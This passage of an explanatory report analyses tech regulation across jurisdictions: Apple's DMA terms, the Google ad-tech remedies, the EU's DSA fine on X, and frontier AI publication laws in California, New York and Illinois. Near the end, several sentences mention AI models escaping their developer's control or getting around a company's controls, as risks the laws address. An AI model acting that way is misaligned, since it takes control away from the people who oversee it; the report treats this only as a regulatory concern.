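| Another app store, or the web | €5 | €5 |

The developer in the example above would now owe €100,000 on sales through a rival store. But Apple says the vast majority of developers pay the reduced rate of 15% in its own store. With Apple's 5% charge on top, a rival store can beat that rate only if it covers all its costs, including payment processing, with less than 10% of sales. Alex Moore of the campaign group Open Web Advocacy told Xinhua that the charge would still give Apple a major advantage.

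Apple says the new terms resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. A Commission spokesperson welcomed lower fees and wider choice for developers, according to ABC Color's *La CE da la bienvenida a las nuevas condiciones de Apple* (2026), but the Commission also said it would monitor how Apple carried out the terms.

The EU has thus changed how Apple does business in the EU but not elsewhere. Apple lets users download apps directly from websites "only in the EU". When South Korea regulated app stores, Apple made the required changes only there, and when the Dutch competition authority objected to its payment rules for dating apps, Apple changed them only for those apps and only in the Netherlands, as Fletcher recounts. In June 2026, Apple announced another set of iOS changes for Brazil.

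### The cost of a local rule

Europeans have gone without some Apple features because of the DMA. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back three features from the EU that year because of the Act's rules on access for rivals: its Apple Intelligence AI tools, a way to control an iPhone from a Mac, and a new form of screen sharing. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. In September 2025 Apple called for the Act's repeal and complained of having to delay a live translation feature for its earphones. It brought that feature to the EU a few months later.

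Apple argued that it could not yet open these features to rivals without putting users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the 2024 announcement as a sign that Apple was avoiding competition. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because a real engineering problem and an attempt to turn customers against the law would look much the same.

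Either way, Apple can withhold a feature, an option that the invented company in the first section did not have. It can stay in a market worth many billions and leave out only the part that would bring an expensive duty. This costs Apple far less than leaving would, but it also harms people the law is meant to help.

The Commission nonetheless issued two decisions in March 2025 specifying how Apple must let other companies' products work with its devices. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission expects makers of smart watches and earbuds to gain access to important iOS features as a result. It also reports that alternative app stores have emerged and that more than 40 companies use the DMA's rules on moving personal data. However, the Commission was assessing its own law, and it conceded that the DMA had not reached its full potential and that some gatekeepers'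 approaches might delay or limit compliance.

If the EU has misjudged one of these rules, most of the harm will fall on Europeans. The DMA neither gives iPhone owners in Canada a rival app store nor takes features away from them. This is why one jurisdiction can impose such rules alone with little objection from users elsewhere.

Some conduct rules are harder to confine to one jurisdiction. The DMA requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services, and a conversation can easily cross the EU's border. Fletcher thought WhatsApp would have to extend the connection abroad, stop messages at the border, or leave the EU. Meta's first connections, announced in November 2025, were for WhatsApp users in Europe, so limiting the connection by region may be more workable than she expected.

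The DMA also contains transparency duties, and their effects reach beyond Europe. Gatekeepers must publish a yearly report on their compliance and a description of how they profile consumers. A Canadian developer can read Apple's report but can't use the EU terms to sell to Canadians.

### Selling part of Google

A structural remedy changes what a company owns, usually by making it sell a business. Two authorities have considered one for Google's advertising technology.

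When someone opens a web page, a program called an ad server chooses which advertisement to show, and an ad exchange runs an instant auction among advertisers for the space. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading ad exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of a US federal court in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the worldwide markets for both kinds of product, chiefly by tying its two products together.

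The Justice Department and 17 states asked the judge to order the sale of AdX, Google's ad exchange. They also wanted Google to publish the code for the final auction in DFP, its ad server for publishers, and perhaps to sell the rest of DFP later. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), they argued that Google could otherwise still abuse its control of the whole chain. A sale would have changed the business everywhere, because newspapers in both Madrid and Ohio would have had to deal with the new owner.

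Brinkema refused to order Google to sell AdX in September 2026. She found structural remedies "neither realistic nor needed" and wrote that distrust of Google alone could not justify a sale, as quoted in The National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. American case law requires a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court breaks up a company, and she held that the government had not shown one.

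The judge ordered changes in conduct instead. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that Google may no longer make access to one product depend on using the other, and that websites can again set different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's own expert estimated that this second change alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. The judge also replaced one of the government's more drastic demands, that Google publish its code, with a transparency duty. Google must explain how DFP selects advertisements and provide a file for each one showing the competing prices and why the winner won.

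A monitor will check that Google complies. The rules will last six years instead of the 15 the government had asked for, and Google plans to appeal the finding that it broke the law (The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*). Montoya thinks the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies.

Judge Brinkema's conduct rules for Google will also apply worldwide, which shows that conduct rules stay local only if the court or lawmaker limits them to its own territory. The markets in the case were worldwide, and Google is based in the United States, so the court can enforce its order without another country's help. The EU has less power over Apple, and the DMA requires changes only in the EU.

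The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over the same business in September 2025, and its preliminary view was that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the American ruling. If the Commission ordered a sale now, it would impose on American websites and advertisers a remedy that an American court had just rejected.

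Some structural remedies apply to a company's business in only one country. The United States made ByteDance give up control of TikTok's American business and left the rest of the company alone, though it acted for reasons of national security. An ad exchange is much harder to divide by country, because advertisers in one country buy space on websites in another.

### Experiments or fragmentation

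Governments that regulate the same few companies separately can learn from one another, but their rules can also conflict. Fletcher, an economist then on the board of the UK's competition authority, asks which is more likely.

The first argument for separate laws is that nobody knows the best way to regulate an app store. The EU wrote fixed rules into its statute, while the UK planned to let a regulator write rules for each company. Governments that act later can see what worked and cover products that earlier lawmakers missed. Different laws also don't always produce conflicting results. Many authorities review the same international mergers under slightly different rules and usually reach similar conclusions.

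Fletcher illustrates the opposite case with app stores. One country might require Apple to allow rival stores, another to let users make a rival store their default, and another to allow downloads from the web. Others might regulate access terms or cap fees. Each rule might be sensible on its own, but Apple would have to either follow all of them everywhere or build a different system for each country.

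If Apple builds a separate system for each market, the small developers these laws are supposed to help have to learn a different set of rules for each one. Users in poorer countries may get none of the laws' benefits, because their governments lack the resources to regulate or a market large enough to make companies comply. Separate systems also raise companies' costs, some of which they will probably pass on. Conflicting rules would be worse. If two governments required WhatsApp to connect to rivals through incompatible technical standards, Meta might drop the feature.

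Fletcher argues for more alignment without choosing a side. Countries could copy each other's laws, agree on technical standards or enforce their rules together. Joint enforcement would also make it harder for companies to object that a required change is disproportionate. Google might reasonably make that objection to redesigning Android for Britain alone, but hardly if a dozen regulators required the redesign together.

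Apple's record since 2023 supports Fletcher's worry about fragmentation more than it supports hopes of a single worldwide solution. Fragmentation could still allow useful experiments. Because Apple allows downloads from websites only in the EU, researchers could compare European iPhones with those elsewhere to see whether such downloads bring more competition, more fraud or neither. Fletcher warns that learning from these differences requires studying a law's effects after it comes into force, and that regulators may have to make companies hand over the data.

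### American trade threats

Six of the seven gatekeepers have American parent companies; the exception is ByteDance. Fletcher suspected that the EU had kept its thresholds fairly low partly to avoid looking protectionist, since low thresholds could cover European firms such as Booking.com. Booking.com is run from Amsterdam but also has an American parent.

In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies, and named the DMA among the laws it would examine. In August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or digital market rules. In December the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies, including Spotify and SAP.

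The EU kept the DMA. In an August 2025 joint trade statement with the United States, it promised not to charge online services for using telecoms networks, and both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU did not commit to changing the DMA. In its April 2026 review, the Commission concluded that the Act needed no amendment.

The EU may have made concessions in how it enforced the Act, where they are harder to detect. Apple's fine was a small fraction of the maximum, and some observers suspected the Commission of trying not to provoke Washington. The August 2026 settlement could also be read as a concession, but Apple cut its fees and let more companies run app stores, so it looks more like the Commission got much of what it wanted without a second fine.

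Trade agreements can also limit regulation in advance. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, none of the three may require access to a company's source code or to the algorithms expressed in it. An exception lets regulators and courts require disclosure to themselves, but Fletcher notes that it doesn't let them order the company to share its code with others as a remedy. It therefore matters a good deal whether a transparency duty requires disclosure to a regulator or to competitors.

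### AI assistants

The DMA has begun to affect AI through products the Commission had already designated. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two decisions about Google, which *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data* (Pala, 2026) describes as legally binding.

The first gives rival AI assistants access to 11 features of Android that Google's own assistant, Gemini, can use. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that six of them, including voice activation and continuous access to the microphone and camera, must be open to any app if the user consents. Google can require certification for the other five, such as operating other apps on the user's behalf, but independent certifiers will decide which assistants qualify. Google must have most of this ready by August 2027.

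Under the second decision, Google must share anonymised data on what people search for and click on, in return for a fee based on its costs. Both ordinary search engines and AI chatbots that search the web can apply for the data. Sharing starts in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup*.

Google has these duties because it controls Android and Google Search, and the duties don't depend on how good Gemini is. Neither decision covers how a company trains an AI model or tests it for danger.

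The Commission could still designate AI services directly. "Virtual assistants" are one of the Act's ten kinds of service, and the Commission said in its April review that it would assess whether some AI products belong in that category. It was also investigating whether to designate the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. None of the 23 services designated by then was a virtual assistant or a cloud service. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not gatekeepers, stood to gain access to Android and to Google's search data without taking on any duties under the Act.

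## Platform transparency duties: the EU's fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first time it had found a company in breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission presented the case as one about transparency. President Trump called the fine censorship, and in September 2026 his government asked an EU court to let it join the case on X's side.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their own risks, keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, give researchers access to public data, and undergo a yearly independent audit. X reported about 109 million monthly users in the EU in April 2024 and about 95 million a year later. Its duties as a very large platform began on 28 August 2023.

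### The three breaches

Article 25(1) forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The Commission applied it to X's blue tick. From 2009, Twitter, as X was then called, gave the tick to well-known people after checking who they were. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the tick for $7.99 a month. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), impostors then posed as Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug maker Eli Lilly, among others, and the company suspended sales after two days. When sales resumed that December, buyers needed an account at least 90 days old and a confirmed phone number. X continued to call these accounts "verified" and ranked them higher in searches and replies.

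The Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, according to UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator. X breached the Act by continuing to label users as verified after it stopped checking them. To comply, it must stop calling users verified unless it has reliably checked them, explain more prominently what the tick means, and announce the changes to users. It must also stop "misleading algorithmic amplification" of accounts with a tick. X made some changes between May and September 2025, but the Commission did not think they ended the breach.

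Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of advertisements that keeps each ad's details until a year after it last ran. The Commission found X's archive slow and unreliable. It delivered search results in a separate spreadsheet and had no working API, which lets one program request data from another. X must let people search by several criteria at once, show complete results on its own site, respond faster and provide an API.

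Under Article 40(12), platforms must give eligible researchers prompt access to data that is already public on the service, so they can study "systemic risks" in the EU. Twitter ran a free programme for academics until 2023, when the company closed it. For the first ten weeks after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for researchers' applications and charged for its API. It then began taking applications, but the Commission found that it rejected eligible researchers, took too long to decide, and gave those it accepted too little data. Its terms of service also prohibited scraping (automatically collecting public data from a site). X must now provide prompt, free access, publish its standard data limits and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping.

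The archive and the researchers' access are transparency duties in the strict sense, while the rule about the tick is mainly about product design. X can satisfy much of that rule by changing a word and adding an explanation, which resembles disclosure, but changing how it ranks paid accounts alters the service itself. When it set the fine, the Commission similarly described the tick rule, Article 25(1), as one of the Act's few outright bans on specific behaviour and the other two articles as "procedural". It rated the tick breach "particularly serious" because it deceived users directly, and the other two breaches "serious".

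These duties cost more to meet than posting a report online. Among the gains X might have made from its breaches, the Commission listed subscription income from the tick, extra advertising sales due to weak scrutiny, and fees from researchers. X also has to perform these duties every day. It had an archive and an application form, and the Commission took two years to establish that they weren't good enough.

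### Who owed the duty

The Commission addressed its decision to X's Irish company, two American parent companies (X Holdings and X.AI Holdings), and Musk personally. It held them jointly liable for the fine. Much of the later American objection concerns this choice.

The DSA imposes its duties on the "provider" of a service without defining the word. X argued that only the Irish company provided X in Europe, and that the Commission had designated nobody else. The Commission answered that a provider is the whole economic unit that offers the service, however its owner divides it into companies. It borrowed this approach from EU competition law, where courts presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns.

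It also had a practical reason. If people in the United States decide how the site looks and what data it releases, an order that binds only the Irish company may not bind anyone who can carry it out. As evidence of Musk's control, the Commission cited his posts announcing the new ticks and defending the end of free API access.

Earlier in the case, the Commission had also treated SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company as part of the provider, but it dropped them from the final list. Counting more companies raises the maximum fine, which is 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover. A fine of €120 million is therefore lawful only if that turnover is at least €2 billion.

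X argued that its Irish company alone owed the duties under the Act. An EU court could therefore remove Musk and the American parent companies from the case, and the Irish company would still have to run a proper archive. The EU would lose some leverage, since Musk would no longer owe the fine personally and the maximum for future fines might fall.

### Sanctions, an appeal and a compliance plan

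A few weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. Breton oversaw digital policy when the EU adopted the Act, but he had left the Commission more than a year before it fined X. His inclusion suggests that the US government objected to the law as much as to the fine.

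In late January 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the full decision before the EU did (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*). A Commission spokesperson told Brussels Signal that the Commission publishes all its decisions, but only after checking them for confidential information (*US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine*, 2026). The Commission later released the 181-page text (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*).

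X announced on 20 February that it had appealed to the EU's General Court. In a statement quoted in Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal* (2026), it complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation", a "tortured interpretation" of the Act and breaches of its right to defend itself. This is the first court challenge to a DSA fine, so the judges have no earlier ruling on such a fine to follow.

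X worked on compliance while it appealed. In July the Commission accepted its plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access, which addresses most of the December demands. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that the archive will add search filters for an advertisement's content and targeting, show results on the site instead of in spreadsheets, and include each advertisement's full content and web destination. Eligible researchers will get free access to the API, and X will change its terms to make clear that they may scrape public data.

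The Commission first had to consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Board judged X's action plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the changes, until about January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit.

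X will thus have owed these duties for more than three years before an auditor reports on whether the changes work. Several important elections took place in the EU during that time. Researchers who get the data in 2027 can still study those elections, but it will be too late to warn anyone about problems during them. The EU could impose the duty alone, but it did not get the information when it would have been most useful.

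X proposed no new measures for the tick. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, noted that X had already renamed the "verified" status "Premium" (ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta las medidas correctivas propuestas por X tras imponerle una multa* (2026)). The new name deals with the false claim of verification, but the December order also covered how X explains the tick and ranks paid accounts.

On 24 September 2026 the United States asked to intervene in X's appeal and in Musk's separate appeal. Regnier replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission was ready to defend the fine in court. He expected no effect on trade talks, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The appeals were still before the General Court.

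### Changes for Europe or for everyone

The Commission's decision concerns X's service in the EU. Its July notice does not specify where the promised changes would apply, and Regnier's remark about the tick does not settle whether X renamed it only for Europeans. It is therefore too early to count this case as an example of the Brussels effect.

The changes could also spread beyond Europe in different ways. X could show one label in Europe and another elsewhere, though a single label would be simpler. Anyone in the world can read a public archive unless X blocks foreign visitors. But if the archive contains only advertisements shown to Europeans, a Canadian reader won't learn anything about political advertising in Canada from it.

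Researchers' access is similarly limited to research that contributes to understanding risks in the EU. But the researcher may not have to be in Europe, since the Commission told X to drop any conditions about location or affiliation that go beyond those in Article 40(12). A Canadian academic might therefore obtain data to study X's effects on a German election but have no right to data for studying a Canadian one, even though some of the same posts would probably be useful for both.

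The earlier argument for transparency duties depends on a company being able to publish to the whole world at once. The argument works well for a document about the company itself, such as a description of its safety procedures, which may be useful anywhere. Records of what a platform showed people in one place are much less useful elsewhere, even if anyone can download them freely.

### The censorship charge

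House Republicans called the decision a "pretext" and argued that the Commission had punished X for permitting free debate. Their House Judiciary Committee staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), claims more broadly that the Commission has gained enough control over online speech worldwide to suppress views that threaten its power. The committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) cites internal company documents and more than 100 private meetings since at least 2020. According to the committee, officials pressed platforms at these meetings to change moderation rules that also applied to Americans.

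According to Henrys in *United States seeks to join Elon Musk's challenge*, the Commission answers that it was enforcing transparency rules and that its laws do not target any nationality. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the Republicans' release of the decision as the latest attempt to attach a "censorship narrative" to all EU digital regulation.

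On the fine itself, the text of the decision supports the Commission. None of the three findings concerns X's failure to remove a post, and none of the remedies requires it to remove one. The demand about ranking paid accounts comes closest to controlling speech, but the complaint there is that X gave extra prominence to accounts under a misleading label, whatever their owners wrote. The Commission was pursuing its concerns about illegal content and the manipulation of information in a separate investigation, which was still open when *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarised the case in January.

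The critics have a better argument about the Act as a whole, because its transparency duties support other duties that can affect lawful speech. The Commission acknowledged in its decision that keeping researchers out makes it harder to supervise how X assesses and reduces systemic risks. For example, a researcher could use X's data to show that a lawful but misleading claim was spreading before an election, and the Commission could then press X to limit its spread.

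Jim Jordan, the committee's chair, overstated the point when he claimed that the Act requires platforms to systematically remove legal content. EDMO's *US House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan's statement about DSA*, a fact check from an EU-funded network, rejects his claim because the passage he quoted directs platforms to focus on their systems. But it accepts that the Act requires measures against false and misleading information, much of which is lawful, so Jordan had reason to worry about lawful speech.

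The committee's evidence about private meetings is harder to assess because its staff chose which company documents to present and were making a case against the Commission. If the account is accurate, officials influenced speech outside Europe through informal pressure. They would not have needed an advertising archive to do so, and repealing Article 39 would not stop them.

Forced disclosure itself can also be challenged on free-speech grounds, as X has done with a Californian law. This objection is weaker against Articles 39 and 40(12), which mostly require X to open up existing records and do not require it to give an opinion.

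### The political cost

The dispute over X shows that transparency duties can provoke a serious conflict between governments even when their laws don't conflict. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objected that the Commission was reaching companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" and ignoring the corporate veil, the principle that a company's shareholders are not generally answerable for what it does. The department named no American law that X would break by improving its archive or giving researchers access.

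The first complaint is weak as applied to the service, which has an Irish operating company and tens of millions of European users, but stronger as applied to a holding company in the United States. The Justice Department also complained that the Commission had brought in Musk businesses unconnected to X. The final decision was not addressed to SpaceX or Neuralink, but the department quotes a passage that bases the fine on the turnover of either the unit Musk ultimately controls or X Holdings. The court will have to decide which businesses that unit includes.

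TikTok's experience suggests that the archive duty need not cause a fight. On the day the Commission fined X, it announced that TikTok had made binding commitments to fix its own advertising archive (MLex's *X, TikTok see EU decisions after Digital Services Act probes* (2025)). TikTok had agreed to correct the problem and its case did not include a dispute about a paid tick, so an American critic would have weak grounds for complaining that the Chinese-owned company got off more lightly.

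The American response has not removed the EU's legal power to impose these duties. The United States cannot veto the fine. It had to ask an EU court for permission to join the case and must show that it has an interest in the result. Meanwhile, X has promised most of what the Commission demanded.

The political consequences are more likely to influence what the Commission does next. Officials who have seen a former commissioner sanctioned may hesitate to open another case, or choose a smaller fine. Outsiders would struggle to detect this caution, because a case the Commission decides not to open may leave no public trace. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that the Commission also presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential.

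The EU can probably withstand this pressure because it has a large market and negotiates on trade as a bloc. A smaller country that depends on American trade or military protection could pass the same law, with an equally good claim to jurisdiction, and decide that enforcing it against an American company was not worth the trouble.

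## Publication duties for frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

California can regulate most of the leading AI developers within its own borders, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there. In September 2025 it enacted SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as versions of one template. They are a useful test of whether several jurisdictions can impose publication duties on the same companies without interfering with each other.

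| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and the audit |
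| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |

### What developers must publish

The 10²⁶ threshold applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a general-purpose model, including any later training by the developer. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, only a few models exceeded it in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

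Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model or substantial update. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on using it, and a way to contact the company.

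A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, must also summarise in its report how it assessed the model for catastrophic risk, what it found and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers often release alongside a model.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

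These larger developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards they then apply, and how they protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make an important change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

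None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires state approval before a model is released. The company decides what its framework promises, but a state can fine it for breaking those promises. The framework duty therefore governs how the company behaves as well as what it publishes. If a California company promises to test every model in a certain way and its London office skips the tests, the company may have broken California law.

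This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break it than one with a vague framework, and both meet the basic duty to publish. Publication partly offsets this incentive, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare frameworks and see when a company weakens its own.

Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe what kind of information they withheld and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not expressly give any agency the right to inspect that full version, although a state attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

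The fines are small relative to revenue. The main penalty clauses apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue, far below the Digital Services Act's maximum. Those clauses don't cover smaller frontier developers, even though they must publish the short report. But a small fine can be enough to make a company comply when complying costs little, as in the invented example of the safety report.

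### New York's final text and its register

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the text enacted in December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included independent audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines. The final law left out the audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines.

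California and New York now require nearly identical frameworks and reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the requirements are identical, but their wording differs. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A general statement of principles might therefore satisfy California but not New York. A framework written to New York's standard should satisfy both.

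New York also requires the larger developers to register with DIGIT, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The state opened its online registration portal in November 2026. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In September 2026, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* incorrectly reported that registration would become compulsory in November.

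From that date, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement, which companies must renew at least every two years, gives the company's address, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contacts. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and those companies will share DIGIT's running costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of those costs. The daily fine would not keep a large company out of New York, although on paper the requirement resembles a licence to operate. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

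### The link to each state

None of the three laws depends on where the developer has its headquarters, but they differ in how they connect a developer to the state.

The text of SB 53 does not require the developer or the model to have any connection to California. Read literally, it covers a developer in Paris that has never had a Californian customer. Such a company could object that California's courts have no authority over it, and a judge might well read the law more narrowly.

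New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The Paris developer would come under the law if it sold access to a bank in Manhattan, but not if it kept its model out of New York. It is less clear whether the law covers a developer that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download, because New Yorkers could get the model even if the company had never dealt with them.

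The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same wording as New York's law, but only in its registration provisions. Its sections on publication and audits contain no similar wording, so they are as open-ended as California's.

According to the guide on Mondaq, all three laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. That may be how they work in practice, but only New York makes a connection to the state a condition of the whole law. A company that could show it had not developed, deployed or operated a model in New York would not have to report there. To avoid reporting in California, it would have to rely on limits outside the statute.

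A foreign developer with no American offices or assets could also ignore a fine, much as 4chan has ignored Ofcom's. The states have a strong legal claim and strong leverage over companies that are based in the United States or earn much of their money there, unless a court or Congress overturns these laws.

### One model release under all three laws

Suppose a company in San Francisco with yearly revenue of $2 billion releases a model on 1 March 2028 and sells access to it in New York and Illinois. The original training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Further training added 3 × 10²⁵, which brought the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so all three laws cover the model.

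Before the release, the company has registered in New York and Illinois. Its website has one framework that covers the ten topics in the detail New York requires.

On 1 March, the company publishes a system card with the basic facts about the model and summaries of its risk assessments. The summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires. The company withholds the questions it used to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, explains in the card that it did so for public safety, and keeps the full version until at least March 2033.

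*Every three months.* The company sends each state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally.

Illinois requires an independent auditor to check the company's compliance once a year. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

If the company published nothing on 1 March, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, for a combined maximum of $3 million. If it had violated all three laws before, the combined maximum would be $7 million.

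The company needs only one web page for its public documents, because each law requires it to publish on its own website and none requires a separate edition for the state's residents. A researcher in Ohio or India can read the same system card as an official in Chicago. As with the invented safety report, the company would gain almost nothing by hiding the card from people outside the three states.

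The company already complied with the California and New York laws, so to comply in Illinois it only had to reformat its summaries, register again and pay for an audit. It did not have to remove anything it had written for the other two states. Each law sets a minimum that a company may exceed, and each provides that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

Two states' publication duties would conflict only if one state prohibited a company from publishing something the other required. The redaction rules prevent much of this conflict by letting a company leave out what federal or state law forbids it to publish. They do not mention foreign law, so another country's ban on disclosure could still conflict with a state's duty to publish.

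State laws can add to a company's costs even when they don't conflict. Illinois forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. If another state accepted only auditors that it had licensed, the company might have to pay for two audits. Fletcher had a similar worry about rival app-store rules, but the extra work from those rules fell partly on small app developers, while the most expensive frontier AI duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

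New York can add publication duties without another law, because the RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider new ones by regulation. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) to require third-party verification, which would bring New York closer to Illinois. Another of his bills in the New York State Senate would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves.

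Minimum standards would differ from publication duties because the state would be deciding how a company manages risk. Another state could set standards that are hard to reconcile with New York's. Infobae reports that Hochul is also considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced models that get out of control. A company would probably have to build such a mechanism into the model, so users outside New York could get it too.

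### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company published. The company can protect its secrets by making the auditor read them on its premises or by restricting note-taking. It pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result.

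The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the law's publication and framework rules, describe any important departures, and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The report would show, for example, that a company had released a model without running the tests it promised in its framework.

But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The audit makes the company's promises more credible but doesn't require stronger ones, so a developer that perfectly follows an undemanding framework could receive a clean report.

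State officials may not see the whole report either. The company must send a redacted copy to the Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the law also allows redactions when they ask for access to the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The legislature evidently thought they might obtain one, but the law doesn't clearly entitle them to it.

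The published audit could also help the other states enforce their own laws, without any agreement between them and Illinois. California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but it has no auditor to detect violations. If an audit for Illinois showed that a company had ignored its framework, California's attorney general could read the report online and open a case.

### Models used only inside the company

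The duty to publish a report begins when a developer makes a model available to others. A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, for example to write software or help with research, and may never release it. The public might therefore learn nothing about the model's risks.

California covers this gap by requiring large developers to report confidentially to its Office of Emergency Services. They must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. These assessments may include the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

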